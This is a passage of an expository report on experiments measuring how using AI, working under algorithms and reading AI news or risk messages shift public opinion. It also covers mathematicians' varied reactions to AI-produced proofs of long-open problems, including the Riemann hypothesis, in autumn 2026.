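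The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no meaningful effect" on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the one about teachers. Chen's companion video changed what people thought about the nature of AI, but it also made different claims from the other videos. The two studies suggest that a message's claims matter more than its choice of verbs. Neither study tested years of exposure to human-like language, which could still have an effect.

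Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about catastrophic risks from AI to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. One article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the 97 people in this group had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. Their views on whether AI would replace human work barely changed.

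Only this experiment measured views on AI's long-term dangers. The others measured expected accuracy, trust, use or beliefs about AI's mental abilities. Participants rated statements such as the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Human-like wording did not noticeably change their answers. The evidence was too weak to show whether fear of losing control had risen, even in the group that read about catastrophe. A small change would also have been hard to detect because the questions on this subject were different before and after the reading, and everyone saw them in the same order.

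## Experiments on using AI and on being told about it

People who use AI think better of it than people who don't, both in polls and in the online survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), but these surveys can't show whether using AI changed their minds. Several research teams have therefore run experiments that randomly assign who uses AI, or who reads news and warnings about it.

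### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave three work tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Participants had to improve a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts on a universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school entrance test. After the tasks, everyone answered the same questions about AI, their job and politics. The typical participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes.

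The researchers had preregistered their predictions that people who saw ChatGPT at work would fear more for their own jobs, dislike AI more and want more protection from the state. The first two predictions were wrong.

| Share who thought this likely or agreed | Without ChatGPT (%) | With ChatGPT (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine or program will replace me in my job within five years | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 |
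| I will lose my job within five years for lack of technological skills | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 |

The two differences on jobs could easily be due to chance. The other four are unlikely to be, although each could be off by about six points either way.

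The belief that AI threatens humanity fell the most, although using AI to tidy an email teaches people little about that threat. The affect heuristic would predict this result, because enjoying a tool can make even unrelated dangers seem smaller. Familiarity may also have made AI seem less alarming, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Half an hour of use had a large effect compared with the 14-point gap in pessimism between non-users and light users in the Annenberg survey of summer 2026. The comparison is rough because the British participants answered different questions three years earlier. Still, it suggests that use causes part of the gap, at least for a while. Nobody surveyed the British participants again, so the effect may have faded within days.

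All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into their survey. That spring, about one in six of the people the polling company asked had an account. Only 30 per cent of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23 per cent never used it. The experiment therefore shows how a little more use affects people who were curious enough to sign up. Haslberger and colleagues think that complete beginners would have been more impressed. That is plausible for people who had not got round to trying ChatGPT, but those who had avoided it out of dislike might have looked for mistakes and found them.

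Seeing ChatGPT do office work did not make people fear for their jobs. Most participants who used it rated it useful, so Haslberger and colleagues think they pictured it helping them but not replacing them. Another possibility is that they saw how limited it was. At the end, everyone wrote a few lines on how to deal with AI's effects on the labour market. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote less about job losses and more about what AI cannot do, though each shift was only a little over one percentage point. Both explanations may be right. Ruth, the bookkeeper, might be delighted with a program that drafts her emails and also notice that it makes too many mistakes to replace her.

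### Wanting help for other people

The evidence for the third prediction was stronger. On a five-point scale, participants who had used ChatGPT were 0.21 points more in favour of the government providing training for everyone who wants it. Their support for a guaranteed job and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed was also higher, by 0.14 and 0.13 points, but those differences could be due to chance. They placed themselves a third of a point further left on a political scale from 0 to 10.

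Haslberger and colleagues attribute this to sociotropic concern, which also appears in the polls. People who expect to benefit from AI may still think that others will lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and want the state to help those who do. They may also want this for selfish reasons, since unemployment can bring crime and other problems that affect people who keep their jobs.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers did not ask participants whether they expected other people to lose their jobs, and they did not register the explanation in advance. The written answers also fit it poorly. If participants had mainly worried about other people's jobs, they should have written more about job losses after using ChatGPT, but they did not.

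The effects also differed between men and women. Using ChatGPT raised support for helping the unemployed by about 0.3 points among men and lowered it by about the same amount among women. Support for training rose by 0.3 points among men and hardly at all among women. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that support for the unemployed rose overall because two-thirds of the participants were men, so a balanced sample would probably show no rise.

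The *Journal of European Public Policy* later accepted the study, with an abstract that keeps only the best-supported part of the original result. In this version, *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) conclude that using generative AI did not make people feel more at risk but did strengthen support for "activating" policies, which help people into work through measures such as training.

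More direct evidence of sociotropic concern comes from two linked survey experiments that varied whether companies and workers gained or lost. Heinrich, Archer and Witko report in *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive* that what happened to workers shaped people's views of AI policy more than what happened to companies.

### Students who already liked AI

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked students about generative AI before and after they worked with it. Teams of students, some working with AI and some without, wrote one-page research proposals on computer science questions, such as how to detect AI-written essays, and revised them a week later. Human reviewers gave both sets of proposals an average score of 3.6 out of 5.

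The students who worked with AI found it more helpful than they had expected (3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 beforehand), and correcting its output took less effort than they had feared. But it sped up their work less than they had hoped (3.21, compared with 3.53). Their overall attitude was very positive at the start and hardly changed (4.20, compared with 4.29).

Only 19 people were in the AI condition, and not all of them answered both questionnaires. One or two students moving a single step would produce about the same drop in attitude. Confidence in using AI fell from 3.71 to 3.50, but the middle answer had changed from "neutral" to "moderately", which could explain the drop. The analysis also leaves out the students who worked without AI, so the course itself or the month's news could have changed people's minds. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues present the figures as descriptive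 for reasons like these.

Even so, the contrast with the British experiment makes sense. People who start out very positive have little room to become more so, and working with AI can correct their hopes as well as their fears. The British participants were more divided at the start, so a good half-hour with AI could raise their opinion of it more.

### An algorithm as the boss

Asking a chatbot for help is very different from having a computer make decisions about you. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit of King's and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University on how working under an algorithm affects people's views. In February 2023, they recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first asked whether the workers supported using algorithms instead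 of officials to decide things like where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and which defendants to release on parole.

A few days later, the workers could come back for a job that paid either $3 or $1. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen their job, and others that a member of staff had. The jobs were actually assigned at random and involved the same work. Four to seven days after that, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about AI in government again. More than 1,500 people completed this last survey.

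Workers who believed an algorithm had assigned them to their job were less satisfied and put in less effort. But their views on AI in government did not change, whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid job or turned them down for it.

The job contained another test. Each worker rated the tone of eight expert comments, on either the effects of AI or the future of fashion. Some of those who read about AI got seven favourable comments and one critical one, and the others got the reverse. In the last survey, workers who had read mostly favourable comments supported AI in government more than those who had read about fashion. The clearest change was in support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly favourable comments raised it by 12 percentage points, and mostly critical ones lowered it by 8. Support for using AI in parole decisions, which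 was very low to begin with, hardly changed.

People who had been sceptical of AI in government became more favourable after reading comments about its benefits, and people who had supported it became less favourable after reading comments about its risks, so the comments did not polarise the two groups further. The invented political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested in three countries had a similar effect.

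The comments may have worked where the algorithmic boss didn't partly because they were much closer to the survey questions. They discussed accuracy and racial bias, which matter directly when a government decides whom to police or support. A worker who lost a $3 job to an algorithm would have to work out for herself what that meant for food stamps. In everyday life, too, someone whose bank uses a program to refuse her a loan may be angry with the bank without thinking about algorithms in parole hearings.

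The job also made people read carefully, since Margalit and Raviv paid them to rate each comment. A reader who skims the same comments on a phone would probably change less. The "boss" was not generative AI, and the workers saw only a decision about their pay, so the result is weak evidence about how people react to an impressive demonstration.

### News of a breakthrough

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, used articles that were closer to news of a demonstration. In March and April 2024, 1,491 US adults from a probability-based panel each read three short articles. Half read about AI in language, medicine and personal relationships, and the other half read about scientific advances without AI in the same fields. After each article, participants rated how much they trusted the advance, how much it frightened or excited them, whether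 it could benefit humanity and how well they understood it.

The table gives the trust gap in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gap of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Field | AI article | Other science article | How much less people trusted the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
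| Medicine | A program that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic partners | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 |

Nikolova and Angrisani then estimated how much of each gap was associated with the other ratings. Of the part that the ratings could explain, fear accounted for the largest share in language (35 per cent), excitement in medicine (54 per cent) and expected benefit to humanity in relationships (43 per cent). In language, the article about GPT-4 left people more afraid and less excited than an article about babies.

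These figures do not show that fear caused the distrust. The researchers assigned the articles at random but not the feelings, and people rated their fear and distrust at the same time. Someone who distrusts chatbots for other reasons may well call them frightening.

The articles in each pair also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. In the relationships pair, one article is about a product that some people would find sad or creepy, and the other is about a discovery that readers don't have to act on. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same story, such as a cancer test that relies on AI and one that relies on a new chemical. The medicine pair comes closest to this, and it has by far the smallest gap. Every group read something, so the experiment cannot show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust in AI. It shows only that people trusted these AI advances less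 than the other advances they were compared with.

Men and women again reacted differently. In medicine, men trusted the AI advance almost as much as the non-AI one, while women trusted it about 0.35 standard deviations less.

### Dates and doom

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people are more alarmed when AI is forecast to transform the economy sooner. Of the 2,440 US adults who took part, some read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and a control group read no forecast. In general, nearer dates did not make people more worried about losing jobs to AI. Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining. Taken together, the forecasts did increase worry about unemployment, but they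 did not change what people wanted the government to do.

Reminding people of the subject seems to have had more effect than the date. Participants may not have believed the dates, since anyone who thinks forecasters are guessing has no reason to react differently to 2026 and 2060. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two of them could easily be due to chance.

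Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a claim made by critics of the 2023 pause letter, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments with a total of about 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

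The result is good evidence that worrying about one risk does not make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about the critics' complaint, which also concerns newspapers, politicians and research funders. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about both risks, but a minister who spends a year on extinction has less time to deal with biased software.

Campaigners choosing between messages need to know which worry is stronger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes, including jobs, children and human extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, although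 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaign groups, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to what touches their own lives. These explanations may be true, but a ranking of messages can't show why people chose as they did, or that messages about extinction have no effect. Suppose Marta's worry about jobs is 8 out of 10 and a headline raises her worry about extinction from 5 to 7. Hoes and Gilardi would record a clear effect, but in Trippenbach and colleagues' test she would choose jobs over extinction both before and after the headline.

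The most popular message may not produce the most action either. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely thought of taking political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Fear for jobs can also have effects campaigners do not want. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports research from Munich and Vienna finding that people who come to see AI as destroying jobs become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in debates about the future of technology.

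### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told about 180 people at Harvard that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He had written a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and questions followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the event, and could match the answers of 89 people.

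The questionnaire asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unhindered. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, and the average rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. Most people (61 per cent) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 gave a higher estimate and six a lower one.

How much people moved depended on how much they already knew.

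| Heard of the argument before | People | Moved up (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The natural explanation is that an argument changes people's minds most when it is new to them. The expert row amounts to two people, so it isn't evidence that the talk reassured experts.

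The audience was very unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. No comparison group heard a different talk. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may want to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the matched answers exaggerate its effect.

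The event shows that some newcomers in a friendly audience gave higher estimates right after hearing the case for alarm. Hou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that such material can change minds, because they randomly assigned people to read it.

### Why the results differ

Several of these results look contradictory. Using ChatGPT made people like AI, but working for an algorithm did not make them dislike it. Information about AI changed views on policy in one experiment but not in another. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each team compared and asked.

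Experience with AI can mean using a helpful tool or having AI decide one's pay, and there is no reason to expect the same reaction to both. Haslberger and colleagues had British participants rate AI in general, minutes after it had helped them. Margalit and Raviv asked about food stamps and police patrols, several days after the pay decision. Haslberger and colleagues might also have found no effect if they had asked about parole a week later.

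People also held firmer views on some of the policy questions than on others. Few Americans in early 2023 had thought about whether an algorithm should decide where to enforce building rules, so a few comments by experts could shift their views. Most had probably decided long before what they thought of the government giving people money, so a forecast about AI was less likely to change their minds. That would explain why Menon and Zhang could raise worry about unemployment without raising support for a basic income. It does not explain why half an hour with ChatGPT raised support for training in Britain. Training is popular in both countries, so perhaps people are more easily persuaded to support it a little more, but that is a guess.

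New information also affects people more than repetition does. The Harvard audience showed this most clearly, and it may help explain why the dates had a weak effect. By the time Menon and Zhang published their results, most Americans had heard that AI might take jobs, so a date may have added little to a worry they already had. A surprising demonstration would probably have more effect than another forecast, and a second demonstration of the same kind would probably have less than the first.

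### From the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026

The experiments with the strongest designs are mostly the oldest. Haslberger's team and Margalit and Raviv collected their data in 2023, and Nikolova and Angrisani in early 2024. Among the recent studies, the Harvard survey had no comparison group, the study of student teams had 19 people in the AI condition, and the test of campaign messages measured preferences.

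The finding that using AI does not make people fear for their own jobs is the one most likely to be out of date. In July 2023, participants had to paste the text into ChatGPT, read what came back and decide what to submit, so they could see what was left for them to do. An agent that reconciles a month of invoices by itself leaves Ruth much less to do. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), published by Haslberger's university, the University of St.Gallen, notes that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more widely. The recent rise in job worries in the Quinnipiac polls fits this, but those polls can't show whether the workers had used an agent or only read about one.

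The 2023 data fit two explanations of why people liked ChatGPT, and these predict opposite effects of a more capable system on general liking. If people liked ChatGPT because it was useful, they should like a more useful system more. If they liked it because it turned out to be less powerful than they had feared, they should be less fond of a system that does the whole job.

The results on information might have lasted better, because how people respond to arguments depends less on what AI can do. But Margalit and Raviv warned that people's openness might be temporary, and the Democrats and Republicans in their February 2023 sample held similar views of AI in government. The parties have since moved apart on AI, and voters who know their party's position may discount an expert who disagrees with it. The same eight comments could now have a smaller effect, or could start to push the two sides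 apart.

Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a larger experiment with 3,000 people in each of two countries, the United States and Germany. Participants watch one video of expert predictions about the economy and another that simulates an AI system as a coworker or a competitor. Each video has a hopeful and a gloomy version. This will allow a direct comparison between being told about AI and encountering it, though watching a simulated coworker is not the same as working with one.

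Researchers could test the agents themselves by giving a current agent to a random half of a group of office workers for several weeks and a free chatbot to the other half. This would also test the claim that unimpressed people have only tried old or free versions. A worker could easily become more impressed, more grateful for the help and more afraid for her job at the same time.

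## How mathematicians reacted to the AI proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In the earlier cases, people could often doubt that AI had done anything remarkable. That was much harder here, because mathematicians could read the proofs and a computer had checked every step of the most famous one. Few denied the achievement, but mathematicians still split between alarm and excitement, so doubt about what AI can already do explains little of this split.

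### The two announcements

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems across mathematics, by the count in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, it also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying of one proof, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

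The second announcement concerned prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians know roughly how many to expect in any range. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in effect that the true count is never too far from that expectation. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the checks. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof. Other mathematicians also checked it with several programs, in case one had a fault, and found that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it.

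Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one in 2035.

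### First reactions

Two days after OpenAI's release, the group blog Proofs and Prompts began gathering short responses from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A reaction can be counted as alarm if it dwells on harm or loss, as excitement if it dwells on gains, as both if it gives weight to each, and as dismissal if the writer thinks the results show little about AI. Three of the first six responses on the page fit none of these categories.

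| Reaction | Count | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 | Henry Wilton: "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for" |
| Excitement | 0 | |
| Both | 2 | Nicholas Williams: "a lot of new facts", but "the end of an era"; Henry Bradford: hopes for a bright future but worries about the next generation |
| Dismissal | 0 | |
| Astonishment with no verdict | 3 | Tim Santens: "almost unbelievable"; Roman Sauer: "I am stunned"; Xiaolei Wu: "It looked unreal" |

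Other readers could sort these six reactions differently. Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative", and anyone who counts admiration as hope would move Sauer and Santens to excitement. A stricter reader might move Bradford to alarm. Six reactions are too few to estimate shares for the whole collection, but some came from people who accepted what AI had done before deciding how they felt about it.

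The closest thing to dismissal comes second-hand from Wu, a group theorist who found almost every major open problem in the field on OpenAI's list. Wu noticed other people saying that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important, which resembles the AI effect that followed GPT-4's bar exam result. Wu added, "I had already passed that stage".

The blog's hosts published each reaction with only the writer's name, without their job or career stage, to make clear that mathematicians were all facing this together. As a result, readers can't tell from the page whether students were more alarmed than professors.

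### New mathematics to explore

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), dated the day before the release, calls AI's effect on the growth of mathematical knowledge "extremely exciting" but says it comes "at a steep price". Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to uncover a great deal of interesting mathematics, which people could explore, interpret and connect. For that to work, they argue, the profession must give up its "ownership culture", which judges people by what they proved first, and reward deep understanding, judgement and the ability to explain.

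Tao has also objected to treating mathematics as a race. In September, he and more than 20 other Fields medallists published a declaration warning AI companies not to use unsolved problems merely as benchmarks for climbing the rankings. According to DeepTech, more than 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, was more optimistic and called the Riemann proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, with machines supplying an answer first and people then working out why it is true and what to ask next. Yau has a stake in that future because he is founding a journal of AI-assisted mathematics.

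In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, who studies the equations of black holes, gives the fullest argument that mathematicians will still have plenty to do. He thinks proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics, and he compares two achievements from the nineteenth century. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas changed the whole of algebra. Klainerman thinks AI can now do work like Abel's, but he sees no evidence so far that it can do work like Galois's.

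Klainerman names a harder task in advance, so he is not simply moving the goalposts. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The solution shows that the equations can break down in a contrived case, and Klainerman says this teaches little about real fluids. He would be more impressed by a proof that the equations never break down outside a small set of exceptional starting conditions, which he thinks is far beyond both people and AI today.

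The remaining doubts about AI's capability therefore concern the future. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young people. Optimists and pessimists about AI risk likewise agreed more about the present than about what would follow.

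### Careers and the point of doing mathematics

Students have the most to lose if universities need fewer mathematicians. In October, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of 268 people, mostly graduate students and some postdoctoral researchers, at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main results.

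| Question | Negative answer (%) | Positive answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | Lower: 70 | Higher: 9 |
| Motivation to do research | Less: 77 | More: 10 |
| Getting a job with the prospect of tenure | Harder: 76 | Easier: 7 |
| Using AI for research | Dislike: 55 | Like: 31 |

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that people chose whether to answer the survey, and that the students who ran it stress that it is not representative. Discouraged people had more reason to take part. But even if those whose chances of staying had fallen were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 44 per cent, still well above the 17 per cent whose chances had risen. A bigger limitation is that the question records only the direction of change, so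 somebody who went from 95 to 90 per cent sure of staying counts the same as somebody who went from 90 to 10. The answers also predate the Riemann proof, which may have made the mood worse.

The respondents' reasons were partly financial. One asked, in effect, whether a university would rather pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher or buy a professor $2,000 of AI computing. About 17 per cent of the 268 respondents were already paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, so any dislike of AI among them didn't come from having seen only a free version. DeepTech suggests they subscribed mostly for fear of falling behind.

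Some established mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in digesting AI's proofs, finding the ideas in them and explaining them to others. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do nothing but this, even though most said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply or for its beauty, with solving problems only third. Several doubted that anyone would pay for such work, or suspected that AI would end up doing it too. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound, but somebody who has never climbed up from the valley will not understand why the bridge has to be there.

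Others mourn a way of life. In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, writes of a "collective adventure" that she had believed would never end, and compares using AI to doping in sport. She also blames mathematicians themselves for having rewarded prizes and publication counts for years. A.T. (2026), an undergraduate in Britain, writes in *Math, Beauty, and Ego* that people do mathematics both for its beauty and for their own pride. AI separates these motives, in A.T.'s view, because a theorem proved by a machine can still be beautiful but gives nobody the pride of having proved it.

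*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) summarizes the conflict: "The advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may diverge." The same proofs can delight somebody who cares mainly about advancing mathematics and frighten somebody who depends on the profession's survival, and most mathematicians care about both.

### Anger at the companies

Much of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. Wilton objected that the company named no authors and bypassed the journals, and that its models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had shared for free. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said the release had "annihilated" his field of research. Klainerman uses AI constantly in his work and wants to use stronger models. But he calls the release a "hostile mass release" because it left mathematicians to check hundreds of papers and find the ideas in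 them. He wants universities and public funders to set up a consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools and guarantee that nobody trains models on their unpublished ideas.

Respondents to the MIT survey said the fear of losing ideas had already made them wary of discussing unfinished problems, even over coffee. One described a visitor who agreed to work on a group's problem without AI but emailed the group an AI-generated proof a few days later.

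A new group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release with the line "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) thought the anger was unfair, and in *The Mathocalypse* he imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was self-taught and had sent him pages of new formulas. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, slow down and prevent a catastrophe. His position shows that someone can welcome the mathematics and still distrust the companies that produced it, which supports the idea that trust in AI's owners influences reactions separately from beliefs about what AI can do.

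### An empty triumph?

After the Riemann proof, the debate turned to whether a proof that people can't follow is worth having. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because they contain ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. A proof also lets readers, in principle, check a theorem for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. A computer can establish that a formal proof is correct without anyone understanding it. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, so their objection would stand even if the computer never made an error.

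The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill about 250,000 pages, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Someone reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, had taken the opposite view a month earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. On that view, the Riemann proof is already valuable. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption.

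The proof may also become easier to understand soon. Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof's central approach, which adapts an older argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and he expects others to simplify the proof enormously. Within days, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a version for human readers. Proofs by people can also be unwieldy. Klainerman and his colleagues needed well over 2,000 pages to prove that certain black holes are stable, and his most important goal now is a shorter proof that shows why. The long AI proof could be a similarly useful first step for number theorists.

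De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger when applied to AI proofs in general. Many experts will gladly spend years on the Riemann hypothesis, but few will do so for the 300th problem on OpenAI's list. If AI keeps producing proofs faster than people can understand them, there will be a growing share of mathematics that is true and available but that nobody understands.

### A warning sign named in advance

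Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no AI result could serve as a fire alarm because people could always dispute its meaning, but he thinks this one is harder to dispute. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. After earlier successes, a sceptic could reasonably say that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that argument is weaker for a problem chosen beforehand.

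Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium can't yet be used in a bomb, but the same process may soon produce some that can.

Klainerman, writing before the Riemann proof, doubted that success in mathematics leads to AI that keeps improving itself. He argues that AI systems get better at goals people set for them, and that nobody could have written down a goal that would lead a machine to invent calculus or evolutionary theory. This doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky, who limits his claim to things that can be tested. Engineers can test whether a change makes an AI system faster or more accurate without inventing anything like calculus. The disagreement therefore depends largely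 on how much of AI research consists of such testable steps, which a proof in number theory can't settle.

It is also unclear from the post who named the hypothesis as a warning sign. Even if many specialists did, they had not agreed on what anyone should do once it was proved. The proof did change some forecasts. Within a week, the chance on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another great open problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50.

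Yudkowsky had already been alarmed about AI for many years before the proof. He and Alpöge both think it is a sign of something much larger than mathematics. Alpöge wrote that he felt the loss of a "guiding light" but saw "one dawn across science of something far greater". Like the imaginary Nadia and Owen, they expect fast progress but disagree about whether it will be good.

### How far mathematicians can stand for the public

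Mathematicians' views are a poor guide to how much of the public feels alarmed or excited. Even within the profession, the evidence comes mostly from those who chose to speak. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited colleagues to explain their views and describe their career and economic circumstances, which the collection of short reactions had left out, but he said the questionnaire was not a rigorous survey. An anonymous commenter replied that they still had no idea what people thought "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions".

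A later online poll also has weaknesses. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, pointed out that the poll admits only people who have published in a mathematics journal in the past five years. It therefore misses many students, the group with the most at stake. After each answer, participants see how everyone else has voted, so later participants may follow the majority.

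The mood may also depend heavily on timing. That summer, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic, at least about the near future. They had found AI helpful in limited ways and expected it to keep complementing them. The MIT survey covered different people, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it fits the idea that people are comfortable with AI as an assistant and less comfortable when it does the part of the work they are proudest of.

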